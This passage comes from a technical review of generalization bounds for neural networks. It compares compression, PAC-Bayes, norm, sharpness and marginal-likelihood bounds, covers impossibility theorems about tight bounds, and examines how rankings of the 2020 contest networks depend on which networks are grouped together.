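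| Dataset | Error of random guessing | Bound, prior fixed without data | Bound, starting from a network trained on another dataset | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten classes) | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | — | 40.9% |

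Several of these bounds are barely non-vacuous, but the claim to explain generalization also rests on experiments in which Lotfi and colleagues changed the data or the network and checked whether the bound changed as it should. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network compresses better than a fully connected one with the same number of weights, and it gets a tighter bound. Shuffling the pixels removes this advantage, because the convolutional network's filters rely on neighboring pixels being related. When the labels are shuffled, every network that fits the data compresses to a file too large for the size of the training set, and the bound on its error is 100%.

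They also used the bounds to test the popular theory that the randomness of SGD is what leads training to networks that generalize. Training without that randomness, on all the images at every step, gave nearly the same bounds. The bound was 75.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.7% for SGD, and 11.2% on MNIST, compared with 11.6%. They conclude that the randomness may help but isn't needed to understand why networks generalize. The MNIST comparison is fairly convincing. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less so, because the true errors could differ greatly when both bounds are near 75%.

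Lotfi and colleagues claim less in their paper's discussion than in its title. They write that they are only "scratching the surface" and that their bounds favor smaller networks, although larger ones usually generalize better. The bounds also apply to the compressed networks, and nobody had shown how to extend them to the uncompressed networks that people use.

### Tight bounds that explain little

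The tightest bounds in the table come from training the prior on part of the data. For example, one can train a network on the first half of the images, center the prior on that network, and compute the bound on the second half. The bound is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the second half.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that a bound whose prior is learned from half the data explains almost nothing. It accounts only for the change from the prior to the final network, and the best bound usually comes from hardly changing the prior. All the learning then happens while constructing the prior, and the second half of the data acts as a test set. To confirm this, they skipped the final stage, tested the prior directly on the remaining images, and got guarantees at least as good as earlier published bounds of this type.

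This is a serious problem for anyone who would judge theories by tightness alone, and the researchers who raised it hold the records for tightness. They propose comparing only bounds whose priors use no training data. That is sensible, but it means that a bound of 58.2% can be better evidence for a theory than one of 16.6%, so tightness can't be the only criterion.

Zhang and Louis object that even the compression bounds with fixed priors are tight for the wrong reason. They computed the bound's two parts, the compressed network's training error and a complexity term, for training sets of different sizes. The training error was large, and it grew with more data until it was close to the test error. The complexity term, meaning the divergence before division by $n$, stayed almost flat as the training set grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound mostly measures the damage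 from compression and does little to explain why the original network, which has almost no training error, generalizes.

The choice of $d$ may answer part of this. Zhang and Louis show flat curves for particular values of $d$, such as 10,000. When $d$ is fixed, the length of the file can change little, and a list of fixed length will fit a growing dataset less and less well. Lotfi and colleagues instead choose $d$ to get the best bound for each problem, and their files for MNIST and ImageNet differ in size by a factor of more than 100. A fairer test would choose $d$ again for each size of training set.

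The large training error is harder to defend. A compressed network that misclassifies many training images can have a small gap and a fairly tight bound, but the network that needs explaining gets every training image right. The same problem undermined part of the 2018 margin study, where networks that had barely learned the training data had small gaps for trivial reasons. Dziugaite and Roy's noisy networks are less open to this objection because they misclassified under 3% of the training images.

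### Bounds for language models

Compression also produced the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, which predict the next word or word piece (token) in a text. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) covered models with over 800 million weights and found that larger models got better bounds. But Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

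Each document had counted as one training example, so $n$ was small and the files had to be tiny. The 2024 study counts tokens instead. Tokens in a document aren't independent, which rules out the usual proof. However, the difference between the loss on a token and its expected loss given the preceding text is zero on average, whatever that text is. Azuma's inequality, which applies to sums of such differences, gives a bound of the same form, with $n$ now the number of tokens.

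LLaMA2-70B, an openly available model, has 70 billion weights, so storing it at two bits per weight takes 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the bound is only about 0.2, which is then multiplied by the range of the loss. The model therefore needs no special training, only the ordinary rounding of weights that people already use to save memory. This answers much of the complaint that the bound describes a severely weakened network.

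In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. It covers the expected loss if one redrew each next token after the same preceding texts as in the data. It doesn't cover performance on new preceding texts, which most people would mean by generalization. Lotfi and colleagues defend the use of this expected loss by showing that an estimate of it tracks the performance of GPT-2 models of different sizes on other tasks, with a correlation of 97.9% for accuracy. That supports their choice of quantity but doesn't test how well the bounds themselves rank models.

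Newer bounds get tighter by covering less of the learning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models trained further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. They first train a large update to the model, then train a second, much smaller update to imitate it. The bound depends only on the size of the smaller update. If that update took 100 bits and the training set had 10,000 problems, the penalty would be about 6 percentage points, provided the model answered each problem many times.

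Their guaranteed accuracies are within 6–11% of the measured accuracies of the fine-tuned models, and 9–51% above the models' accuracy before fine-tuning. For practical purposes, these bounds are excellent. But they take the original language model as given, so they show that the last stage of training didn't overfit but don't explain why the model could learn mathematics from such a small update.

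Other work lets training change even less. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives non-vacuous bounds for choosing a model's written instructions without changing its weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a sharper theorem than earlier compression work to certify models that grade other models' answers. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes the best bounds for neural networks in general as significantly weaker than estimates from a test set.

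### Where uniform convergence must fail

Better compression and sharper theorems might close this gap, but some methods of proof can't close it in every case. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved that in some overparameterized settings, every bound based on uniform convergence is nearly vacuous even though the trained classifier generalizes well.

One of the examples is a linear classifier with a few inputs that carry the label and thousands that contain only random noise. Training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$, so the weights include some of every training example's noise. Suppose the informative inputs contribute 4 to the score of the correct class, and a training example's own noise contributes another 32. The training examples then score about 36. A new example's noise is almost perpendicular to the weights and contributes nearly nothing, so its score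 is about 4, and the classifier still classifies the example correctly.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the noise contributes $-32$ instead of $+32$. The scores fall to about $-28$, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. But the reversed dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original.

A uniform-convergence bound must hold for every classifier in the class on nearly every sample. Any set of samples with a total probability above one half includes some sample and its reversed version. The classifier trained on one has a true error near 0% but an error of 100% on the other. The bound must be at least as large as the gap between these errors, so it is close to 100%. Restricting the class to classifiers that training produces doesn't lower the bound, because this classifier is one of them.

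The result means that theorists can't assume a vacuous bound is always due to carelessly chosen constants. It doesn't show that uniform convergence fails for CIFAR-10 networks, and it is consistent with the non-vacuous bounds for noisy and compressed networks.

### No bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, ask whether a bound of any kind could be *uniformly tight*, meaning close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They consider any function $\mathcal E$ that takes a trained classifier $h$ and its training set $S$ and estimates the classifier's true error. A class of classifiers is *estimable* with accuracy $\varepsilon$ if some such function satisfies

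$$|\,\mathcal E(h,S)-L(h)\,|<\varepsilon$$

with high probability, whichever algorithm produced $h$ and whichever distribution produced $S$. They consider only distributions for which some classifier in the class makes no errors, which makes the estimator's job easier and a negative result stronger.

Their theorem concerns a class with VC dimension $d$ and a training set of $n\le d/2$ examples. For large $d$, every estimator is off by at least about

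$$\frac{d-n}{4d}$$

for many combinations of algorithm and distribution. With $n=d/2$ this is 1/8, and it approaches 1/4 when $d$ is much larger than $n$.

The proof compares two situations that the estimator cannot distinguish. Suppose we label each of 100,000 images by a coin flip and train on 50,000 of them, using a model class that can produce every labeling.

- One algorithm has a favorite labeling, and outputs it whenever it agrees with the training data. By luck, the favorite is the true labeling. The algorithm's error is 0%.
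- Another algorithm picks at random among all labelings that agree with the training data. It gets about half of the 50,000 unseen images wrong, so its error over all the images is about 25%.

In both cases the estimator receives 50,000 random labels and a classifier that matches them and looks random on the other images. Each pair of labels and classifier has the same probability in both cases, so the estimator can't give systematically different answers. If it answers 0%, it is wrong about the random algorithm by 25 points. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is wrong by 12.5 points in both cases.

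The lucky algorithm is contrived, since it has the right answer before it sees any data. Gastpar and colleagues reply that the failure extends beyond this case. The estimator must fail on about half the draws for either the lucky algorithms or the random ones, and the random ones include every way of fitting the data perfectly.

They also give an example with an actual margin bound. Points are spread evenly over a sphere and labeled by which side of a plane they fall on, and the learning algorithm happens to favor the correct plane. It makes no errors, but some training points lie very close to the plane, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large.

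In their view, the theorem applies to VC, norm, margin and sharpness measures and to PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, because all of these use only the class, the trained network and the training set. They suggest that it partly explains why Jiang and colleagues found so many loose bounds. The theorem can explain why a bound that holds for every distribution is loose on some of them, but it can't explain a bound of 450% on a network with a 14% error, because the mistake it proves unavoidable is at most 25 percentage points.

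### Knowing the algorithm doesn't fully help

An estimator might do better if it also received a complete description of the training algorithm, because it could then distinguish the lucky algorithm from the random one. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that even with this description, no estimator can be accurate on every distribution for an algorithm that learns certain sets of functions well.

Their example is parity functions. A parity function looks at a fixed subset of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity function has an error of either 0 or 1/2.

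With fewer examples than input bits, the data can't determine which function is correct. Suppose the algorithm prefers functions that ignore the first bit. If the true function ignores it too, the algorithm's error can be 0. If the true function uses the first bit, the training set will sometimes fit both kinds of function, and the algorithm will choose the wrong one and have an error of 1/2. The estimator can take this preference into account, but it gets the same training set and the same output in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

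For the algorithms in the theorem, the estimate is off by at least 1/4 with a probability of at least 0.14, or at least 0.32 if the algorithm is deterministic and is given at least six examples. With 11 possible labels instead of two, the estimate is off by about 0.45 with a probability of over 0.4, so it is little better than choosing at random between the two possible errors.

The researchers concede that parity functions are very different from photographs, but they answer that neural networks can represent these functions and that SGD can learn suitable sets of them with some specially designed architectures. That makes the theorem relevant to some networks, but it doesn't show that the theorem is relevant to the networks in the ranking studies.

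### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't rule out a bound that is tight for particular data and a particular algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that theorists state which distributions a bound is meant for, or which functions the algorithm can't learn. As an example, they spell out the assumption that Dziugaite and Roy's result seems to make, which is that on data like MNIST, SGD usually finds a flat region not far from its starting point. The 16.1% bound is valid without this assumption, but its tightness depends on it.

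Compression bounds can be useful in practice despite the theorem. The proof treats all $2^{100{,}000}$ labelings of the images as equally likely, and at most $2^{8{,}000}$ of them can come from a file of exactly one kilobyte. A compression bound can be good on those few and useless on nearly all the rest without contradicting the theorem. If real photographs and their labels belong to the few, the failure on the others matters little. The dispute is then about why natural data are like this, and counting all possible labelings can't settle it.

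Gastpar and colleagues also acknowledge that one may not care about uniform tightness, since it is easy to check whether a bound is tight for the network at hand. This seems right for someone who wants a certificate, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants a theory, because we should be able to use a theory to predict where its bounds will be tight.

A loose bound can rank networks well, but the theorem's proof also shows that no measure ranks correctly in every setting. The lucky and the random algorithm produce the same distribution of classifiers and training sets, so any measure computed from these has the same distribution of values for both and can't be used to determine which algorithm has the lower error. A measure can still rank well on a restricted population, such as convolutional networks trained by SGD on CIFAR-10.

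## The view that a theory must track the data and ignore irrelevant changes

A theory that covers only certain kinds of data should at least predict how the error changes when those data change. Networks make fewer mistakes when trained on more images and more mistakes when trained on corrupted labels. On this view, a good theory reproduces both effects and their sizes, and its predictions do not change when a small change in training leaves the error the same. Ranking tests are less demanding because they score only the direction of a change.

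### Bounds that grow with more data

Some bounds rise with more training data even though the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes. To make the networks comparable, they stopped each run once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of images $m$ grew, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but two spectral bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error fell by a factor of about 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8.

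The bounds grow because of the weights. Apart from constants, one of the two bounds is the square root of the 2019 study's spectral measure, divided by $\sqrt m$. It therefore contains the product of the layers' spectral norms and the distance from initialization, with each layer's distance divided by its spectral norm. The product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$, and the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. If the five layers share the product's growth equally, each spectral norm grows as $m^{0.2}$. The numerator then grows faster than the $\sqrt m$ in the denominator, and the whole expression grows as $m^{1+0.4-0.2-0.5}=m^{0.7}$, close to the measured rate.

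Measuring distance from some other point would not have helped. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on separate samples, the distance between their final weights also grew with $m$.

VC bounds avoid this problem because they use the number of weights, which doesn't depend on the data. Theorists replaced that number with norms to get tighter bounds, but the norms grow with the training set. How much they grow depends on the training procedure. These runs used one image per step, and the bounds grew less with larger batches.

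Nagarajan and Kolter, however, want a bound to shrink at the same rate as the error, which is stricter than requiring it to move in the right direction. VC bounds fail this test because they shrink at one fixed rate for every dataset, whereas the error of real networks falls faster on some datasets than on others.

### Seven requirements

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, made a list of what a predictive theory should get right and graded the existing families of bounds against it. Three of the families appear here:

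| Requirement | What the predicted error should do | VC dimension | Norms and margins | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data complexity | Be higher for harder datasets and corrupted labels | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Training-set size | Follow the true error as the data grow | Fails | Unclear | Meets |
| Architecture | Reflect differences between designs | Fails | Unclear | Unclear |
| Optimization | Reflect the optimizer, batch size and similar settings | Fails | Unclear | Meets |
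| Tightness | Be close to the true error, or at least non-vacuous | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Cost | Be practical to compute | Meets | Meets | Unclear |
| Rigor | Follow from a theorem whose assumptions hold | Meets | Meets | Unclear |

The grades are informal, and "unclear" covers both mixed and missing evidence. Valle-Pérez and Louis don't add the grades up, and they don't want to judge a theory only by its average or worst case, because they think the right test depends on what someone wants from a theory. For example, an engineer choosing between architectures needs a theory that meets the third requirement, while someone deciding whether to collect more data needs one that meets the second.

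A correct explanation could take a lot of compute to evaluate, so failing the compute requirement is no evidence against a theory. The first four requirements, by contrast, concern predictions that an experiment can contradict.

### Small changes in training

Louis later returned to the question with Shuofeng Zhang, and they added a requirement that isn't on the list of seven: a measure should not change much when the network's performance doesn't. They call a measure "fragile" if small changes in training drastically alter its value or trend but barely affect the error.

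Their main example is the path norm, which had done well in both large ranking studies. They trained ResNet-50, a residual network with about 50 layers, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and had no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. The test error was nearly the same in all three cases.

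Changing the learning rate reversed how the path norm responded to corrupted labels. On 10,000 images, with SGD and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the share of wrong labels rose, but with a learning rate of 0.1 it increased. A hundredfold change in the learning rate is large, but with Adam a tenfold change was enough to reverse the trend.

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. It gradually decreased with SGD and rose from about 0.01 to 1 with Adam. Zhang and Louis suggest that training can still lower the cross-entropy loss at this stage by making all the scores larger, and that Adam amplifies this growth.

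They offer linear regression as a possible model for the dependence on data size. When many weight vectors fit the data, different training methods can find different ones. If a method finds the one with the smallest $\sum_i|w_i|^p$, for some $p$ between 1 and 2, then its $\ell_r$ norm keeps changing with more data when $r<2(p-1)$ and levels off when $r>2(p-1)$. For example, the sum of absolute weights ($r=1$) keeps changing for $p=1.8$ but levels off for $p=1.4$, so the learning curve of the same norm can depend on which solution training finds. It is still a conjecture that this happens in ResNet-50.

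The PAC-Bayes bound measured from zero was less sensitive to training settings, but its curves for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical as the training set grew. The true errors were far apart, and they fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. This held for both Adam and SGD.

That result is hard to reconcile with the table above, which lists sharpness-based bounds as meeting the data-complexity requirement. The 2020 grade was based on a few earlier experiments, mostly with corrupted labels. In the later tests, even the response to corrupted labels depended on the optimizer. At a learning rate of 0.01, the PAC-Bayes measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 with Adam but stayed between 12 and 13 with SGD.

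### A score for instability

To compare many measures, Zhang and Louis take all pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. For a measure $C$, the score is

$$\operatorname{median}\;\bigl|\ln C_a-\ln C_b\bigr|$$

over these pairs. A score of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks that are equally good. Dziugaite and colleagues had given such pairs no weight, because their order may be due to noise, so this score uses the comparisons that the worst-case test leaves out.

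The experiment covered two datasets and three architectures, with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table gives the median over the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

| Measure | Score | Typical factor between equally good networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes bound, from zero | 0.084 | 1.09 |
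| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness, averaged over noise | 0.238 | 1.27 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, from zero | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialization | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about $10^{28}$ |

Some of this variation could come from randomness in training. A second version of the score therefore takes the median over pairs trained with different settings and subtracts the median over pairs that differ only in random seed. This score was still large for the norms, so the settings caused most of the variation.

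Zhang and Louis say that a low score doesn't make a measure correct. The number of weights scores a perfect zero but is still a poor predictor. The magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes bound probably scores low because it behaves much like a count of weights, as it did in the 2019 study.

A high score can also mislead. Taking the square root of a measure halves its score without changing how it ranks networks. The product of spectral norms multiplies about 50 numbers in ResNet-50, so a threefold change in each layer is enough to change the product by a factor of $10^{24}$. Per layer, that is no worse than the path norm's change. The score also doesn't show how much a measure differs between networks that generalize well and networks that don't. If that difference is a factor of 1,000, a factor of three matters little.

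### Changing the weights but not the function

Two networks can have the same test error but compute different functions, so a defender of the path norm could say that this happened with Adam and SGD. Zhang and Louis rule out this explanation in one case by inflating the weights in a way that provably leaves the function unchanged.

They consider a network whose output stays the same when one multiplies all its trainable weights $\theta$ by a positive number $c$. Normalization layers can produce this property, because they divide the scale out again. At the enlarged weights the slope of the loss $L$ is $c$ times smaller, so a training step with a learning rate $c^2$ times as large gives

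$$c\,\theta-c^2\eta\cdot\tfrac1c\nabla L(\theta)=c\,\bigl(\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)\bigr).$$

The new weights are again exactly $c$ times those of the original run. The theorem extends this to SGD with momentum and weight decay. If one raises the learning rate exponentially and adjusts the weight decay to match, the weights after $t$ steps are $\alpha^{-t}$ times the original ones, for some $\alpha$ below 1. With $\alpha=0.9999$, the weights after 100,000 steps are about 22,000 times as large as the original ones, yet the network has computed the same function as the original at every step.

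In an MNIST experiment, this procedure raised the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed near 10%. This result rules out using those measures on raw weights. It is a weaker objection to the 2019 study, because Jiang and colleagues folded the normalization into the weights before measuring, which cancels this kind of inflation.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) had made a similar argument against sharpness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, based on rescaling consecutive ReLU layers. If the product of two consecutive weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, should be 6, the loss for an input of 1 is $(w_1w_2-6)^2$, and its curvature in the steepest direction at any perfect solution is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. That is 26 for weights of 2 and 3, but about 1,800 for weights of 0.2 and 30. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make this curvature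 arbitrarily large at any minimum where it isn't zero.

Measuring flatness by volume has the opposite problem, because it can't distinguish between minima. By this measure, a minimum is flat if a large connected region of weights around it has nearly the same loss. Dinh and colleagues showed that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this region has infinite volume at every minimum (unless a layer's weights are all zero), because the weights can be rescaled without limit.

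These proofs show that sharpness alone can't be what makes a function generalize. They don't refute the correlation that Keskar and colleagues found, because they don't show that ordinary training produces such lopsided weights. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) adds that rescaling whole layers can make a flat minimum sharp but can't make every sharp minimum flat, because it doesn't change the ratio of curvatures within a layer.

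The same problem affects PAC-Bayes bounds that use Gaussian noise around the weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) points out that two ReLU networks that compute the same function can get arbitrarily different bounds. Both bounds are valid, so one could use the smaller, but the paper instead proposes computing the bound in a representation that removes the differences due to rescaling. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) defends combining sharpness with the size of the weights, since a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other.

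According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), Jang and colleagues redefined sharpness in 2022 using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the weights changes the network's predictions. Correcting only for the rescaling of whole layers may not be enough, because single neurons can also be rescaled, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several invariant measures of sharpness, mostly on transformers, the architecture behind language models, and found that even these correlated poorly with generalization. They tended to follow training settings such as the learning rate.

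### The marginal-likelihood bound

Valle-Pérez and Louis avoid the problem by measuring the *marginal likelihood*, $P(S)$, of the training set $S$, which doesn't depend on the trained weights. It is the probability that a network with random weights labels every training image correctly. This probability is tiny for any real dataset, but much less so when the correct labels follow a pattern that random networks of the same design tend to produce.

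Their bound is for two classes. Suppose one draws a network at random from all those that fit the training set, in proportion to how often random weights produce each function. With high probability, its error $\epsilon$ on new data satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\;<\;\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1\gamma}{n-1},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of an unlucky training set and $\gamma$ (here not a margin) that of an unlucky draw.

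With 10,000 images and $\delta=\gamma=0.01$, the error is below about 9.7% if $P(S)=e^{-1000}$. If the labels are instead chosen by coin flips, a typical labeling can't be much more probable than $2^{-10{,}000}$, because there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible labelings and their probabilities add up to one. The bound is then about 50%, which is the error rate of guessing. Corrupting only some of the labels gives a bound between these two.

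The bound also follows the learning curve, for a reason that is easy to see if the labels arrive one at a time. $P(S)$ is the product of the probabilities of guessing each label correctly, given all the earlier ones. If $\epsilon_i$ is the chance of a wrong guess after $i$ examples, then $\ln\frac1{P(S)}$ is roughly the sum of the $\epsilon_i$. Suppose the error falls as $b\,i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, as it often does in practice. Then

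$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} b\,i^{-\alpha}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,b\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The bound falls at the same rate as the error and stays above it by a constant factor, which is 2 for $\alpha=0.5$. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a precise version of this for large training sets, though the exact factor needs a further assumption about how the errors vary.

In this derivation, each label serves as a small test before it joins the training data, so the bound is close to an average of test results on smaller training sets. A critic could object that the bound predicts learning curves because it is calculated from something close to one. But the calculation needs only the architecture and the training set, so it does show that the architecture's built-in preferences are enough to predict much of the error.

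Working with functions instead of weights also tightens the bound. Many weight settings give the same function. Reordering 512 hidden units, for example, gives $512!$ equivalent networks. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound usually counts only the weights near one of them, while $P(S)$ counts every setting that fits the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than that between the corresponding distributions over weights.

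They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets, each reduced to two classes. The bound rose with label corruption, usually ranked the datasets correctly, and roughly matched the rates at which the errors fell. It also correctly predicted that average pooling would beat maximum pooling (both are ways of summarizing neighboring positions in an image). Among modern architectures, the correlation between bound and error was clear but imperfect, and the differences in error were small.

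Zhang and Louis later tested it by shuffling pixels. A fully connected network's architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors, so shuffling every MNIST image in the same way leaves its task unchanged. Its error stayed near 3% and the bound stayed at 14.2%. Shuffling each image independently at random destroyed the pattern, raising the error to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. ResNet-50 relies on neighboring pixels, so shuffling every image in the same way raised its error from about 2% to 5% and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%.

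### What the bound leaves out

Nobody can compute $P(S)$ exactly for a large network. Valle-Pérez and Louis use the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions that depends only on how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs are correlated. They estimate these correlations from randomly initialized networks and use them to approximate $P(S)$. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of training images, which limits the method to about 100,000 images.

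The bound's authors judge that it meets the requirements on data complexity, training-set size, architecture and tightness, but fails the one on optimization because the calculation doesn't include an optimizer. Whether it meets the requirements on computational efficiency and rigor remains unclear. The theorem covers networks drawn at random from those that fit the data. Applying it to SGD relies on experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD reaches functions with roughly the same probabilities as this random sampling.

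The calculation also ignores differences in width, because it treats every network as infinitely wide, and it leaves out feature learning, the way hidden layers adapt to the data during training. The bound's stability under changes of optimizer therefore doesn't count in its favor, just as it wouldn't for a count of weights. In the 2019 ranking test, the bound would vary only with depth, so its Ψ could not exceed 0.14, less than half the path norm's.

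*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) warns against using the marginal likelihood to choose between models. The guarantee, an upper bound on the error, applies to a model fixed in advance, and choosing among several adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of their number. For 19 architectures the penalty is about 3 nats, which is negligible with 15,000 images. A more serious problem is that a model with a lower bound can still have a higher error, even when the bounds are valid.

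### Objections and replies

One of three objections that Zhang and Louis discuss is that measures should respond to the optimizer, because it helps determine which function the network learns. They agree, and say they object only to large changes in a measure when the network's error and predictions stay essentially the same. The weight-inflation experiment meets that condition exactly. In the ResNet-50 experiments, the errors match but the predictions may not, so these experiments are weaker evidence.

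Another objection is that better versions of these measures already correct for scale, and that only the naive versions are fragile. Zhang and Louis answer that they tested normalized and margin-corrected versions and still found reversals. But their own scores partly support the objection. Magnitude-aware sharpness typically varied by only 27% between equally good networks, and it was also among the better predictors in the ranking studies.

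The last objection is that the marginal-likelihood bound is a poor standard for judging other measures. It describes an idealized network, and its stability may come from leaving out things that matter in practice, such as data augmentation and feature learning. Zhang and Louis accept most of this and call the bound a "calibration tool, not an oracle". They recommend repeating the same tests where the Gaussian process is a bad model of the network. If the bound no longer tracks the error there but an invariant measure of the trained weights still does, they would count that as evidence for studying the trained weights.

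## Does the verdict depend on which networks are compared?

A measure's ranking score can change sign when the collection of networks changes. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found an example among the networks that the organizers of the 2020 competition released. They analyzed 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 trained on SVHN, divided into ten groups. Networks in the same group have the same depth but differ in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

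In the SVHN collection, two measures showed one trend within the groups and the opposite trend when Martin and Mahoney pooled them, an example of *Simpson's paradox*.

### A norm, a power law and a reversal

Both measures use only the weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are the squares of the factors by which the layer stretches inputs in different directions. The *log spectral norm* is the logarithm (base 10) of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over the layers. Martin and Mahoney take an average because a sum would mostly reflect the number of layers. Norm-based bounds suggest that networks with smaller values generalize better.

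The *power-law exponent* describes how the large eigenvalues are spread out. One fits the upper end of their distribution with

$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$$

and averages $\alpha$ over the layers. If $\alpha=2$, doubling $\lambda$ cuts the density to a quarter; if $\alpha=4$, it cuts it to a sixteenth. A small exponent therefore means that a layer has relatively many very large eigenvalues. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the log spectral norm by 2 but leaves the exponent unchanged. Martin and Mahoney's theory is that training builds correlations of many sizes into the weights, which lengthens this upper tail, so networks with smaller exponents should be more accurate.

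They compared both measures with test accuracy, not with the generalization gap. The table gives Kendall's τ inside the groups.

| Group | Log spectral norm | Power-law exponent |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 7 layers | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| SVHN, 10 layers, several batch sizes | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| SVHN, 10 layers, one batch size | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| SVHN, 13 layers | 0.01 | −0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, average of six groups | 0.61 | −0.41 |

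Within the groups, networks with larger norms tended to be more accurate, the opposite of what the bounds suggest. Networks with smaller exponents were also more accurate, as the power-law theory predicts. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the SVHN groups, both trends reversed, so the norm theory appeared to be right and the power-law theory wrong. Neither trend reversed when they pooled the CIFAR-10 groups.

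Six invented networks show how this can happen:

| Network | Test accuracy | Log spectral norm | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 90% | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Shallow | 91% | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Shallow | 92% | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Deep | 80% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Deep | 81% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Deep | 82% | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Of the 15 pairs, six compare networks of equal depth and nine compare a shallow network with a deep one. The network with the larger norm is more accurate in all six equal-depth pairs and less accurate in the other nine, so the pooled τ between norm and accuracy is $(6-9)/15=-0.2$. For the exponent, every sign is reversed, so its τ is $+0.2$.

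Now suppose the collection had five shallow networks and one deep one, with the same trends. Ten pairs would have equal depth and five would not, so the τ for the norm would be $(10-5)/15\approx+0.33$. This differs from the earlier τ only because the mix of networks has changed.

Martin and Mahoney point out that the pooled trend and the trend inside groups are often both correct, and that which one to use depends on the question. Someone choosing a depth needs to know how networks of different depths compare, while someone adjusting dropout needs the trend at one depth. But a theory that small norms cause good generalization should predict both trends correctly. The pooled SVHN result is also weak evidence for that theory, because the collection has only three depths. Three depths can be ordered in six ways, so an irrelevant measure has a one in six chance of ordering them correctly.

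The strongest result for the exponent, a τ of −0.87, needs similar caution. The settings listed for that group allow only six networks, so the exponent ordered 14 of the 15 possible pairs correctly.

Martin and Mahoney also tested a combined measure, which multiplies each layer's exponent by its log spectral norm before averaging. This measure removed the paradox in the SVHN collection, which they suggest explains its earlier success on published networks. But it was nearly useless within the CIFAR-10 groups. Its τ was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six, and 0.70 in the wrong direction in the sixth.

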